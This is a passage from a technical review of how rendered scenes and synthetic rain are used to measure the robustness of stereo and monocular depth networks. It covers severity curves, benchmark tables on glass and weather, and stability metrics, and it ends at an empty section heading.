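Game engines use shortcuts for reflections that can cause errors in a stereo test. One shortcut copies the reflection from parts of the scene already visible in the image, so an object outside the frame is missing from the reflection, and may be missing for only one of the two cameras. Another reuses a panorama of the room made in advance. Suppose a flat, mirror-like screen faces the cameras from 3 m away, and a lamp stands 2 m in front of it. The screen's disparity is 126 pixels. In a real mirror the lamp appears 2 m behind the surface, so its reflection has the disparity of an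 object 5 m away, 75.6 pixels. If the engine treats the panorama as infinitely distant, the reflection has a disparity of zero. A model that matches the reflection instead of the screen would be off by about 50 pixels in reality and by 126 in the test.

Rasterisation also tends to handle thick or curved glass poorly, because it usually imitates refraction by distorting the picture behind the glass. Thin wires can break up into dashes. To hide this, many engines blend each frame with previous ones, so traces of the old setting may remain in the first frames after the tester changes the hazard.

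Ray tracing traces light paths backwards from the camera as they bounce around the scene or pass through glass, so mirror reflections, refraction and lens blur follow from the geometry. The defocus dataset mentioned above uses ray tracing to produce its blur. For each room, Blender rendered 45 images with different combinations of aperture and focus distance, plus one that was sharp throughout and supplied the ground truth.

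The main weakness of ray tracing is grain. Each pixel is an average over randomly chosen light paths, and fog, dim rooms and light focused by a glass need a very large number of paths to render smoothly. Grain is a particular problem on a blank wall, where it adds texture that shouldn't be there. If the renderer uses the same random numbers for both cameras, the grain falls on the same pixels in both images and suggests a disparity of zero. Software can remove the grain, but it may also remove the faint pattern the tester wanted to study.

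UnrealStereo could use a ray-tracing plugin, but Zhang and colleagues rendered most of their images by rasterisation because they had too few suitable 3D models. Unreal Engine has since added built-in ray tracing, so testers now have less reason to accept rasterisation's shortcuts for glass and mirrors.

### Adding rain to photographs

A tester can also add bad weather to a real photograph. The methods below use the estimated depth of each pixel, unlike the uniform grey veil described earlier.

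Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, based their method on the physics of rain. Most drops are too small or too far away to see individually and together act like fog. The share of an object's light that gets through is

exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d)

where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and d the distance, here in kilometres. At 100 mm per hour, about 87% of the light from an object 20 m away reaches the camera, compared with 50% from an object 100 m away. If the depth estimate puts the second object at 50 m, the method lets through 71% of its light and makes it too clear.

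The larger drops appear as streaks. A simulator calculates where each one falls, and the program picks a matching streak from a database and adjusts its shape and brightness to the scene. The program then restores the photograph's original average brightness, since a real camera would adjust its exposure. For rain falling at 100 mm per hour, all this took about two minutes per image on one processor core.

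The team tested rates of 5, 25, 50, 100 and 200 mm per hour. These are high, as weather services generally call even 10 mm per hour heavy rain. Most of the losses they reported are for the top of this range:

- Six object detectors, tested on KITTI, lost at least 12% of their dry-weather score at 200 mm per hour. Three of them lost 25–30%.
- Segmentation networks, which assign each pixel to a class such as road or car, lost almost 60% in strong rain on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes. One network, ESPNet, was among the best three of six in dry weather but lost 85% and came last at 200 mm per hour.
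- Two single-image depth networks, tested on the driving dataset nuScenes, had about three times their dry-weather error at 200 mm per hour. The metric was the squared relative error, which gives large mistakes extra weight.

The paper's abstract gives a sixfold increase in depth error instead, which probably refers to a second version of the rain. The physical method leaves out wet roads, reflections and clouds, so the team also trained a network to make dry photographs look rainy and then added the simulated streaks. At the same rainfall, this version roughly doubled the depth error again. However, the network sometimes added false details, such as the reflection of a pole that didn't exist.

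Tremblay and colleagues also ran three models on real rainy images from nuScenes. The detector's score roughly halved, from 32.5% to 16.3% (another table in the paper lists 24.7% and 11.1%), and the segmentation score fell from 40.8% to 18.7%. The depth error rose by only 19%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the synthetic rain was too harsh, because the real images had a different mixture of hazards from the rendered ones. They were gloomy and had drops on the lens, but they showed no visible falling rain, and nobody had recorded how hard it was raining.

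A more recent method adds the wet surfaces explicitly. Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026), in *Rain Beyond Streaks*, present CascadeRS, which uses one existing network to estimate depth and another, SegFormer, to find the ground. It then works in four steps:

1. It flips the upper part of the photograph onto the road, blurs it and blends it in as a reflection.
2. It adds puddles with random outlines, restricted to the ground.
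3. It adds fog that thickens with distance.
4. It draws ten layers of streaks, with long, bright ones in front and faint ones further back.

The first step, a flip around the far end of the road, is a rough approximation. It works for distant buildings but misplaces the reflection of a nearby lamp post, which should begin at the foot of the post.

Tijink and colleagues rendered rain in the Cityscapes validation images at ten intensities, from 10 to 100, and ran three segmentation networks on them. They measured accuracy by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by their combined area, then averaging over classes. SegFormer's accuracy fell gradually as the rain got heavier, while that of FastSeg and GCNet fell much faster at high intensities.

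For comparison, they plotted each network's accuracy on real rainy images from the ACDC dataset as a flat line, because ACDC doesn't record rain intensity. SegFormer's curve starts above this line and ends below it. We can't infer the intensity of the real rain from where they cross, because ACDC shows different streets, and a network trained on Cityscapes might do worse there even in dry weather. Separating the effect of rain from the effect of changing datasets would require dry photographs of the ACDC streets taken with the same camera.

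The results for an object detector show how misleading a single crossing point can be. The scores below are average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, places their outlines more accurately and raises fewer false alarms.

| Images | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry Cityscapes | 32.2 | 5.9 | 31.0 | 57.3 |
| CascadeRS, intensity 20 | 29.8 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 55.5 |
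| CascadeRS, intensity 40 | 27.4 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 52.7 |
| CascadeRS, intensity 60 | 25.3 | 2.5 | 21.4 | 51.6 |
| CascadeRS, intensity 80 | 22.2 | 1.4 | 17.4 | 48.9 |
| CascadeRS, intensity 100 | 19.9 | 1.1 | 14.2 | 46.8 |
| ACDC, real rain | 19.1 | 3.8 | 21.5 | 41.7 |

Over all objects, the score on the heaviest synthetic rain is close to the score on the real images. But this rain makes small objects much too hard and large ones too easy. The score for small objects matches the real one at an intensity between 20 and 40, and the score for medium objects matches at about 60. The score for large objects doesn't match at any intensity. One possible reason is that many ACDC images have raindrops on the lens, which CascadeRS doesn't reproduce.

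The results also depend on the rendering method. The same detector scored only 11.7 on images with physics-based rain at 100 mm per hour, from an earlier version of the 2020 study. CascadeRS intensities have no physical unit, so the two scales can't be matched. Within CascadeRS, a different depth network produced denser fog at the same setting.

SegFormer's results have another weakness because the same network locates the ground for the puddles and is then tested on the images. If it labels a pavement as a wall, the pavement stays dry. This could partly explain why SegFormer does better than the other two networks. The 2020 study has a similar overlap, since it used the Monodepth family of networks to place the rain in nuScenes and then tested one of that family. Cityscapes comes with hand-made labels, which a tester could use to place the puddles instead.

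There is some evidence that the wet surfaces are realistic enough to be useful. When Tijink and colleagues added synthetic rain to 30% of SegFormer's training images, its accuracy in real rain rose by 10 percentage points on roads and 13 on pavements. Accuracy on buses fell by 13 points, but buses are rare in the training images.

Neither study rendered rain for stereo pairs. CascadeRS places puddles and streaks at random, so separate runs on the left and right images would put them in different places. Tremblay's simulator gives every drop a position in space, so it would be easier to adapt.

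Image generators such as Gemini can also add rain. But Tijink and colleagues found that the amount of rain was hard to control and that Gemini sometimes removed moving objects from the street, so the original labels would include cars that are no longer in the image.

### When more than one thing changes

Zhang and colleagues say their tool varies a hazard "while keeping the rest of the scene intact". The tool does change only one number in the settings, but that number can affect the image in several ways.

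A shinier television screen also reflects more of the room. A reflected bookcase gives the screen a detailed pattern with the wrong disparity, while a reflected bare wall leaves it almost blank. The same roughness can therefore cause very different errors, and a curve of error against roughness depends partly on how the room is furnished.

Changing the scale of a wall's pattern can introduce a different hazard, because game textures often repeat. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a pattern that repeats every 5 cm on a wall 3 m away has a period of about 12 pixels. Stretching the pattern tenfold increases the period to about 117 pixels. At some scales, a stereo model could confuse neighbouring copies of the pattern, as with the fence posts in the previous section. The error could then rise and fall during the sweep for reasons that have little to do with blankness.

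Glass should leave some visible trace in the image even at the most severe level of the test. A real window pane reflects roughly 8% of the light that hits it head-on, however clear it is. If the virtual glass has no reflections and its opacity reaches zero, the pane disappears from the image but remains in the ground truth. Even a perfect matching algorithm couldn't detect it then, and a model could find it only from the frame or other surroundings.

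Baked lighting can cause the opposite problem, where something should change but doesn't. To save time, Unreal can calculate shadows and indirect light in advance and store them with the scene. If a tester then moves a lamp or turns a red wall white, the old shadow or the red tint on the floor may remain. Zhang and colleagues used baked shadows but don't discuss whether this affected their sweeps. It probably matters little for a television screen but much more for a sweep of the lighting. Game engines also imitate a camera's automatic exposure, so a bright reflection may darken the whole picture unless the tester switches this feature off.

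Nugent and colleagues are unusually open about side effects, listing what else each of their 12 kinds of change alters. Only three (new lighting, a new material for one object and new materials for all objects) leave the depth of the entire scene unchanged. When they enlarge an object, for instance, they also move the camera so that the object covers the same pixels, which changes the view of the background. Even replacing one material with another, such as wood with metal, changes the colour, pattern and shine together.

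The rain studies vary even more effects at once. In CascadeRS, one intensity setting controls the streaks, fog, reflections and puddles. Tijink and colleagues partly separated these effects by adding them in stages. Adding wet-road reflections to the streaks and fog caused the largest further drop in segmentation accuracy, so a test with only streaks would have missed much of the problem. Adding puddles lowered accuracy only a little more.

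A tester can easily detect some of these failures before running any model by subtracting the base image from each altered image. Large differences outside the hazardous region point to a change in exposure, lighting or reflections. Rendering the base scene twice with different random seeds shows how much of the difference is rendering noise.

Subtraction doesn't help with side effects inside the region, such as the bookcase reflected in the television screen. The tester can isolate those by repeating the sweep with the rest of the room changed. If the error rises with shine when the screen faces a bookcase but hardly changes when the screen faces a bare wall, the cause is the reflected pattern, and the tester should report it as the cause.

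## Measuring error as a hazard grows: stereo depth

Zhang and colleagues ran five stereo algorithms on their UnrealStereo sweeps and presented the results at the 3DV conference in 2018. The algorithms date from 2010 to 2016, so their scores are out of date, but the experiment still shows how to measure and interpret a hazard's effect. It covers shine, transparency, lack of texture and depth jumps, each of which breaks an assumption behind stereo matching.

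### What each hazard breaks

The first section described the two terms that most stereo algorithms of that period minimise. Written out for a disparity map d, their sum is

E(d) = Σ E_d(d_p) + λ Σ E_s(d_p, d_q)

The data term, E_d, compares the patch around each pixel p in the left image with the patch d_p pixels further left in the right image, and is low when they match. The smoothness term, E_s, penalises differences in disparity between nearby pixels p and q. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Local methods leave out the smoothness term.

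Shine breaks the assumption that a surface looks the same from both cameras. In the earlier example, a mirror-like television screen had a disparity of 126 pixels, while the lamp reflected in it had a disparity of 75.6. The patches showing the lamp match best at 75.6, so the data term favours that value over the correct 126. The smoothness term doesn't correct this, because neighbouring pixels in the reflection have similar disparities.

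Transparency breaks the assumption that each patch shows only one surface. The glass door from the previous section had a disparity of 94.5 pixels and the wall behind it 47.25, so the data term has two low points. As the glass gets clearer, the wall's low point gets deeper. At some opacity it becomes the deeper of the two, and the pixel's estimated disparity drops abruptly by about 47 pixels. The error at a single pixel therefore changes roughly as a step, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many pixels that switch at different opacities.

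The data term has no clear minimum on a surface without texture. The matching cost on a patterned wall might be 2 at the correct disparity and 30 elsewhere, but on a blank wall it might be about 2 everywhere, so image noise determines which disparity has the lowest cost. The smoothness term can then help only by spreading disparities inwards from the edges of the wall.

Depth jumps break the assumption behind the smoothness term itself. Suppose a pole is w pixels wide and h pixels tall. Giving it the background's disparity raises the data term by some amount g per pixel, or gwh in total. Giving it the correct disparity creates two vertical edges, each with h pairs of neighbours that disagree. If each pair adds a fixed penalty P, multiplied by λ, the edges cost 2λPh. Ignoring the short edges at the top and bottom, the algorithm keeps the pole only if

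w > 2λP/g

With λP = 15 and g = 10, the pole has to be more than 3 pixels wide to avoid being erased, however tall it is. A larger λ would help on the blank wall but would also erase wider poles, so no single setting is best for both hazards.

### Five algorithms, a television and a blank wall

Zhang and colleagues picked algorithms of different types:

- ELAS matches local patches.
- CoR pools the matching evidence over regions of many sizes.
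- SPS-St works with superpixels, which are small groups of similar neighbouring pixels.
- MC-CNN uses a small neural network to compute the matching cost, then smooths the result pixel by pixel. The team tested its fast version.
- DispNetC is a single neural network that turns an image pair directly into disparities.

The comparison is between finished programs, so training data as well as design can affect the results. MC-CNN used the network from its KITTI entry, which was trained on street scenes but tested here on indoor ones. DispNetC was trained on FlyingThings3D, a synthetic dataset of randomly flying objects.

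Each hazard had ten viewpoints, some facing the surface directly and others at an angle. For the three hazards with adjustable severity, the team started with the easiest setting (the roughest screen, the most opaque glass or the clearest wall pattern) and increased the difficulty step by step. They scored only the pixels inside the hazard mask and excluded those visible to only one camera, since these have no match in the other image. They averaged the error at each severity level over the ten viewpoints.

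The table gives the bad-pixel rate and the end-point error (EPE) at medium and high severity.

| Algorithm | Shiny screen, medium | Shiny screen, high | Blank wall, medium | Blank wall, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELAS | 39.1% / 12.2 px | 64.5% / 22.4 px | 47.6% / 9.6 px | 79.5% / 24.4 px |
| SPS-St | 15.3% / 6.4 px | 28.5% / 11.7 px | 20.9% / 5.5 px | 79.8% / 24.3 px |
| CoR | 16.1% / 6.5 px | 27.6% / 11.3 px | 20.0% / 3.9 px | 79.9% / 19.9 px |
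| MC-CNN | 45.2% / 17.7 px | 59.6% / 23.7 px | 39.7% / 7.8 px | 89.5% / 23.0 px |
| DispNetC | 56.7% / 17.1 px | 81.5% / 27.2 px | 81.0% / 15.3 px | 80.9% / 15.3 px |

MC-CNN had the lowest overall error of the five algorithms on both Middlebury and KITTI, but its bad-pixel rate on a moderately shiny screen was almost three times CoR's. Zhang and colleagues attribute the good results of CoR and SPS-St to their use of larger regions, which makes a few misleading matches less harmful.

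The glass door gave a similar ranking. CoR got 30.9% of the pixels wrong and SPS-St 31.6%, compared with 46.4% for MC-CNN, 71.4% for ELAS and 86.5% for DispNetC.

On the thin objects, DispNetC had the highest bad-pixel rate (63.4%, against 42–46% for the others) but the lowest EPE (10.0 pixels, against 11.2–12.0). Zhang and colleagues suggest that DispNetC avoids some over-smoothing because it has no explicit smoothness term. That would fit the numbers, because blurring a bamboo stem produces a smaller error than erasing it, which produces an error equal to the full disparity gap between the stem and its background.

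### Reading a severity curve

A severity curve plots error against severity for one model and one hazard. The useful things to check are where the error starts to rise, how fast it rises, where it levels off, and whether the curve crosses another model's.

The onset is the lowest severity at which the error is clearly higher than in the base scene. Whether a rise is clear depends on how much it varies between viewpoints. Suppose the bad-pixel rate rises by an average of 5 points over ten viewpoints, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error of the average is 12/√10, or about 3.8 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Forty viewpoints would halve the standard error. The UnrealStereo table gives averages without a measure of spread, so the small gap between SPS-St and CoR on the medium screen (15.3% and 16.1%) probably means very little.

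The slope is the change in error rate from one level to the next. From medium to high shine, ELAS's error rate rises by 25.4 percentage points and CoR's by only 11.5. Percentage points are safer than ratios for comparing these changes. MC-CNN fails on more additional pixels than CoR (14.4 points), but its error rate rises by only 32%, compared with 71% for CoR, because it was much higher to begin with. Ratios would therefore make CoR look more fragile.

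Slopes also depend on the severity scale, which is usually arbitrary. Lowering a material's roughness from 0.2 to 0.1 may not be as large a step as lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8. Renumbering the levels stretches or squeezes the curve, but it doesn't change which model starts to fail first, how high the error gets, or which model is better at a given setting. It is therefore valid to compare two models between the same two levels, but not to compare a slope for shine with one for blankness.

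The test needs more severity levels where the error rises steeply. On the blank wall, SPS-St's error rises from 20.9% to 79.8% between medium and high severity, so its estimates go from mostly right to mostly wrong somewhere in between. If the error keeps rising with severity, a tester can find where it passes 50% by rendering the middle setting, keeping the half of the range that contains the crossing, and repeating. Five more settings narrow the range to 1/32 of its original width.

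An error curve can plateau, or stop changing, because the network has already failed, not because it is robust. DispNetC had failed on the blank wall by medium severity, and its bad-pixel rate is about 81% at both medium and high severity. Zhang and colleagues call this an "early insensitivity" to weaker texture and suggest that it comes from the large area of the image the network uses for each pixel.

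Random guessing gives a baseline for judging a plateau. Suppose the true disparities lie between 20 and 80 pixels and an algorithm guesses evenly across that range. If a guess within 3 pixels counts as correct, the correct answers span about 6 of the 60 pixels, so the algorithm gets about 90% wrong. By this rough standard, all five algorithms were close to guessing on the blankest wall. A better baseline would fill in the hazardous region from the disparities around its border, without any matching inside it.

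The bad-pixel rate can also level off while the errors keep growing. On the blankest wall, ELAS, SPS-St, CoR and DispNetC all get about 80% of the pixels wrong, but their EPEs range from 15.3 to 24.4 pixels. Dividing the EPE by the share of wrong pixels gives a typical mistake of roughly 19 pixels for DispNetC and 30 for SPS-St.

Two models' error curves cross when the better model changes with the hazard's severity. DispNetC has the highest EPE of the five models on the moderately blank wall and the lowest on the blankest one. Whether two curves cross can also depend on the metric. On the television screen, ELAS has a lower bad-pixel rate than MC-CNN at medium shine and a higher one at high shine, but its EPE is lower at both levels.

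### From one television to six scenes

The sweeps used one scene per hazard, so Zhang and colleagues also ran the five algorithms on 484 image pairs drawn at random from the six larger scenes. They did not set the hazard severity in these images. The table shows the bad-pixel rates, and its first column covers every pixel visible to both cameras.

| Algorithm | All | Shiny | Blank | Transparent | Depth jumps |
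|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELAS | 25.1% | 22.6% | 56.0% | 42.2% | 43.0% |
| SPS-St | 16.3% | 16.3% | 44.2% | 36.9% | 30.7% |
| CoR | 16.9% | 24.4% | 45.8% | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| MC-CNN | 14.5% | 17.1% | 41.2% | 37.0% | 30.5% |
| DispNetC | 28.4% | 29.3% | 37.3% | 52.7% | 44.8% |

Shiny regions were barely harder than the rest for most of the algorithms and slightly easier for ELAS, probably because the masks include shiny objects that reflect nothing troublesome. Blank regions were much harder, and the error rates of SPS-St and MC-CNN there were nearly three times their overall rates.

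The table only partly supports Zhang and colleagues' statement that SPS-St and CoR again perform best on shiny and transparent regions. CoR is fourth of five on shiny regions, behind even ELAS, and about equal to SPS-St and MC-CNN on transparent ones. MC-CNN no longer has the large disadvantage it had on the television screen. Either the shiny objects in the six scenes were mostly milder hazards, or the result for one television doesn't apply to bathtubs and metal statues.

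DispNetC's results on blank regions are also puzzling. It has the lowest error of the five here, which Zhang and colleagues explain by its robustness when texture is extremely weak. But its 37.3% error rate is less than half the 81% it had on the test wall at both medium and high severity, so extreme blankness can't be the whole explanation. The size of the blank areas may matter more. The sweep blanked a room's entire wall and ceiling, whereas many blank regions in the six scenes may have been small enough to fill in from their surroundings. A second sweep could test this by varying the size of the blank area at a fixed texture setting.

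### How newer networks fill in missing matches

Neural networks have since replaced most of these algorithms. Many networks first build a cost volume, which stores how well each pixel matches at every candidate disparity. It plays the same role as the data term, but the network compares learned features instead of raw brightness. The network then produces an initial disparity map and refines it over several rounds.

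The most important recent addition to stereo networks is information from single-image depth models. *FoundationStereo* (Wen, Trepte and colleagues, 2025), developed at NVIDIA, uses features from one such model, Depth Anything V2. These features carry information about shape even where matching fails, such as in the dark sound hole of a guitar. The team also created a million synthetic image pairs. Adding them to the existing training sets cut the share of Middlebury pixels with a disparity error above 2 pixels from 2.34% to 1.15%. In a separate test with less data, the new network components reduced that share from 2.48% to 1.97%.

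PromptStereo uses the single-image model more directly. As *PromptStereo* explains, the network first rescales the single-image result to match the spread and median of the stereo disparities. It then mixes the two at each pixel:

d_F = c·d_0 + (1 − c)·d_M

Here d_0 is the disparity from matching, d_M is the rescaled single-image estimate, and c is a confidence between 0 and 1 that the network computes from how well the two images agree. For the glass door, matching might return the wall's disparity of 47.25 pixels, while the single-image model returns the door's disparity of 94.5 pixels. With a confidence of 0.2, the mixture is 85.05 pixels, about 9 pixels below the correct disparity. The later rounds of refinement start from this value.

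This should help most on blank walls, where the single-image model can use the room's corners and edges. It is less reliable on mirrors, since single-image models often mistake a reflection for real space. It also depends on c being low where the stereo match is wrong. A clean reflection can match almost perfectly at the wrong disparity, which may give the network high confidence in a wrong answer.

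### Scores on glass and metal

Booster is a set of real indoor photographs with many reflective and transparent objects, and it includes accurate ground truth for 228 stereo pairs. The scores below are for images reduced to a quarter of their original width and height, so an error of 2 pixels corresponds to 8 in the full image. None of the networks had trained on Booster. The GREATEN figures come from *Geometry Reinforced Efficient Attention Tuning Equipped with Normals for Robust Stereo Matching* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from *PromptStereo*.

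| Network | Off by more than 2 px | Off by more than 8 px | EPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptStereo | 3.67% | 1.70% | 0.67 px |
| FoundationStereo | 5.15% | 3.03% | 1.23 px |
| MGStereo | 7.91% | 3.44% | 1.24 px |
| GREATEN (with Depth Anything V2) | 9.81% | 3.93% | 1.53 px |
| BridgeDepth | 11.25% | 4.57% | 1.96 px |
| MonSter | 11.55% | 4.49% | 1.76 px |
| RAFT-Stereo | 16.36% | 9.44% | 3.95 px |

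RAFT-Stereo, a network from 2021, was trained only on Scene Flow, an older synthetic collection that includes FlyingThings3D. The others were trained on more data, and MGStereo had extra training on transparent scenes. Training data makes a large difference. When PromptStereo is trained only on Scene Flow, its share of pixels off by more than 2 pixels rises from 3.67% to 12.13%.

These are large improvements, but the scores cover whole images and don't separate glass from ordinary surfaces. Rearranging the averaging formula from the first section gives the error in the hazardous region:

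E_h = (E − (1 − a)·E_r)/a

FoundationStereo's overall error rate is 5.15%. If difficult surfaces made up 20% of the pixels and the model got 1% of the other pixels wrong, its error rate on the difficult surfaces would be about 22%. The 20% and 1% are assumptions, but the example shows that a model with a low overall error rate can still do much worse on difficult surfaces. Many of the errors are also large. More than half of FoundationStereo's wrong pixels, and just under half of PromptStereo's, are off by more than 8 pixels.

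Small differences in the table aren't reliable. *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Zero-Shot Stereo Matching?* (Yan, Raistrick and Deng, 2025) reports 4.16% for FoundationStereo on the same measure, which reduces PromptStereo's lead from about 1.5 points to 0.5. RAFT-Stereo scores 16.36%, 17.37% or 17.84%, depending on the paper.

A newer network isn't necessarily better on glass. Li and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results on Booster, but their comparison includes only the version of PromptStereo trained on Scene Flow. The stronger version of PromptStereo has less than half the error of their best network, though the two networks were trained on different data.

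GREATEN's results are a good example of how the error rate at one threshold can miss an improvement that appears at another. GREATEN adds surface normals, which describe the direction each surface faces, to an older network called IGEV-Stereo. Its training also adds artificial highlights to the images and replaces patches with content from other pictures, to imitate shine and glass. With both networks trained on Scene Flow alone and without Depth Anything V2, the share of Booster pixels off by more than 2 pixels was almost the same (17.47% for IGEV-Stereo and 17.55% for GREATEN), but the share off by more than 8 pixels fell from 10.88% to 7.09%.

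The number of refinement rounds can also affect error. Going from 16 to 32 rounds reduced PromptStereo's 2-pixel error on Booster from 4.09% to 3.67%, but left it at about 2.8% on a recent Middlebury set. If a vehicle's computer has time for only a few rounds, the tester should run the model with the same number, since the published score may be too optimistic.

Booster gives each network a single score, at whatever severities its photographs contain, so it can't show whether PromptStereo fails gradually or suddenly as a pane gets clearer. Running the current networks on UnrealStereo's television and glass door would be an easy way to find out.

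### Hard surfaces that training leaves out

People who build training data must also choose how severe to make the hazards. Yan and colleagues used Infinigen, the scene generator described earlier, to make many versions of a stereo training set. For each version, they trained RAFT-Stereo from scratch on 5,000 image pairs and tested it on real photographs. The table shows the share of pixels off by more than 2 on Booster and Middlebury, and by more than 1 on ETH3D, a set of greyscale indoor and outdoor images.

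| Materials on training objects | Booster | Middlebury | ETH3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.07% | 9.02% | 3.48% |
| One matt material | 12.73% | 7.21% | 2.77% |
| Only metal and glass | 9.80% | 8.37% | 4.95% |
| All materials | 10.60% | 6.60% | 3.92% |

Training on metal and glass alone gave the best result on Booster but made the network worse on ordinary surfaces. Yan and colleagues then measured which materials caused the largest errors. Eight of the ten worst were versions of glass and metal, many of them completely transparent or completely reflective. They removed these from their final dataset because current networks couldn't learn them without losing accuracy on matt surfaces. They kept materials that were only moderately transparent or reflective.

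They deleted the panes from outside windows instead of replacing the glass with an opaque material, which would have darkened the rooms. This also removed the panes from the ground truth, so a network trained on these images learns to return the distance to whatever lies beyond a window. The NTIRE competition, described in the first section, counts that answer as a failure.

The team also removed thin structures: cacti and sea urchins, for their fine needles, and racks with very small holes. This makes sense for training, since an image with almost no usable information mostly teaches a network to guess. But the severe end of a sweep may therefore contain surfaces that the network has never trained on.

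FoundationStereo also filters its training data, but by image instead of by material. Wen and colleagues trained a first version of the network, ran it on its own training set, and replaced every image in which more than 60% of pixels had a disparity error above 2 pixels. They did this twice. Their examples of rejected images show heavily repeated patterns, reflections almost everywhere, and plain colours under poor light. If a glass door covered a quarter of an image and the network got only the door wrong, the image would pass, so the filter mainly removes hazards that fill most of the image. They also acknowledge that the dataset contains few transparent objects and expect that adding more would make the network more robust.

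This makes the point at which error starts to rise more informative to a tester than the error at the most extreme setting. If the error on a glass door rises while the frame and faint reflections are still visible, the network failed to use available information. If it rises only once the glass is practically invisible, no stereo algorithm could have done much better. Knowing which materials the developers removed from the training data also helps, because a sharp rise just beyond the range they kept would point to that data as the cause.

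### Severity curves for image corruptions

In *DISPBENCH*, Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues (2025) measured severity curves for a different kind of hazard, image corruption. They applied 15 standard corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, frost and JPEG compression, at five strengths. Both images of a pair get the same corruption at the same strength, and the EPE covers the whole image. They tested GWCNet and CFNet, which use convolutions to process an image patch by patch, and STTR and its smaller version STTR-light, which use transformers that can relate distant parts of an image.

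On FlyingThings3D, all four models stayed fairly accurate under changes in brightness and contrast, pixelation and compression. Noise raised the average error from single digits to as much as 100 pixels. Snow, frost and fog also caused large errors, especially for the two transformers, which had been more accurate on clean images. STTR did worse than its smaller version under frost and fog. As with MC-CNN, better scores on clean images didn't predict better results under stress.

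These curves have several limitations. The networks are all older than FoundationStereo, and an average error of 100 pixels could come from moderate errors everywhere or enormous ones in a few places. The weather effects are flat overlays, so the disparity of the frost or snow is unrelated to its distance. Agnihotri and colleagues themselves conclude that corrupted synthetic images don't represent real corruption and that the tests should use real photographs.

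*PromptStereo* reports results in real weather on DrivingStereo, a set of street scenes with laser ground truth. The figures give the share of pixels with an error of more than 3 pixels, for networks trained on large mixtures of data.

| Network | Cloudy | Foggy | Rainy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptStereo | 3.09% | 2.71% | 10.25% | 3.29% |
| FoundationStereo | 2.94% | 2.52% | 11.26% | 3.50% |
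| MonSter | 3.28% | 5.30% | 5.36% | 3.66% |

Fog didn't raise the error of PromptStereo or FoundationStereo, but both did much worse in rain. The streets differ between the four groups and the density of the fog is unknown, so we can't attribute the differences between columns to weather alone. Within a column, however, the networks were tested on the same images. PromptStereo's error is about a third of MonSter's on Booster's glass and metal, but nearly twice MonSter's in rain.

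## Measuring stability: depth from a single image

A single-image depth model relies on learned cues instead of matching, so a new lamp or coat of paint can change its output even though nothing has moved. A tester needs to know how much the output changes as well as how wrong it is. Procedural Depth Evaluation (PDE), a benchmark that Nugent and colleagues at Princeton released in July 2025, measures both using the altered Infinigen scenes described earlier.

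### What changes and what stays the same

The main object in each of the 38 scenes is a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus. Each of the 12 kinds of alteration has up to 60 settings. The main object always stays in view, and the scores below cover only its pixels.

Changing the lighting or a material does not change any true distance, so a perfect model would output the same depth map before and after, and a tester can compare the two outputs directly. When the object moves, turns or bends, the correct depth map changes too, so comparing the two outputs would penalise an accurate model. The tester then has to compare each output with the ground truth for its own scene.

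Two alterations require a correction before outputs can be compared. Rolling the camera around its viewing axis rotates the picture without changing the depths in it, so the team accounts for the rotation. Resizing the object and moving the camera to compensate multiplies all the object's depths by the same factor, which the team can remove by rescaling.

A dolly zoom changes the correct answer, even though it looks harmless. The camera moves back while its lens zooms in (or the reverse), so the object stays about the same size in the image. Suppose the front of a chair is 2 m away and its back is 2.5 m away, which makes the back 25% further away than the front. If the camera moves back 2 m, the distances become 4 m and 4.5 m, and the back is only 12.5% further away. The only sign of this change in the image is weaker perspective.

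### Accuracy, stability and self-consistency

Let x_0 be the model's depth map for the base scene, x_1 to x_N its depth maps for the N altered versions, and t_0 to t_N the true depth maps. Δ(a, b) is the difference between two depth maps on a standard metric, here the absolute relative error (AbsRel). Nugent and colleagues define three measures:

- Average error: μ = (1/(N+1)) · Σ Δ(x_i, t_i), summed from i = 0 to N
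- Accuracy instability: σ = (1/N) · Σ (Δ(x_i, t_i) − μ)², summed from i = 0 to N
- Self-inconsistency: κ = (1/N) · Σ Δ(x_i, x_0)², summed from i = 1 to N

Accuracy instability measures how much the size of the error varies between versions of a scene. Self-inconsistency measures how far the output moves from the output for the base scene, regardless of the true depth.

A model can have zero accuracy instability and still give inconsistent depths. Suppose a fish is side-on to the camera, with its head and tail both 2 m away. In the base scene, a model puts the head at 1.9 m and the tail at 2.1 m. After a lamp is added, it puts the head at 2.1 m and the tail at 1.9 m. Every depth is off by 5% in both images, so the average error doesn't change and the accuracy instability is zero. But the predicted orientation of the fish has changed from facing slightly towards the camera to facing slightly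 away from it. The two outputs differ by about 10% on average, which gives a self-inconsistency of about 0.1², or 0.01.

High accuracy limits how inconsistent a model's outputs can be. If two outputs are both within 5% of the true depth, they can't differ by much more than 10%. But self-consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model that outputs the same flat wall for every image is perfectly self-consistent.

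### What alignment removes

Like the NTIRE organisers, Nugent and colleagues correct each output's scale and offset to fit the ground truth before computing the errors in their main tables, but they fit the two numbers to the main object alone. If a model puts a chair at 3 m instead of 2 m but gets its shape right, this correction removes the whole error. PDE therefore measures errors in an object's shape and largely excludes errors in its distance.

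Four of the nine models (MiDaS, Marigold and the two versions of Depth Anything) produce outputs with an unknown scale and offset, and Nugent and colleagues don't compute self-consistency for them. Suppose such a model outputs 0.20 for a point in the base scene and 0.21 after the lighting changes. If those values stand for 2 m and 2.1 m, the predicted depth has changed by 5%. If the offset is 10 m larger, they stand for 12 m and 12.1 m, and the change is only 0.8%. Determining the offset would require the ground truth, which a self-consistency test is meant to work without. An unknown scale alone wouldn't matter, because it cancels in a relative error.

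### Checking the units

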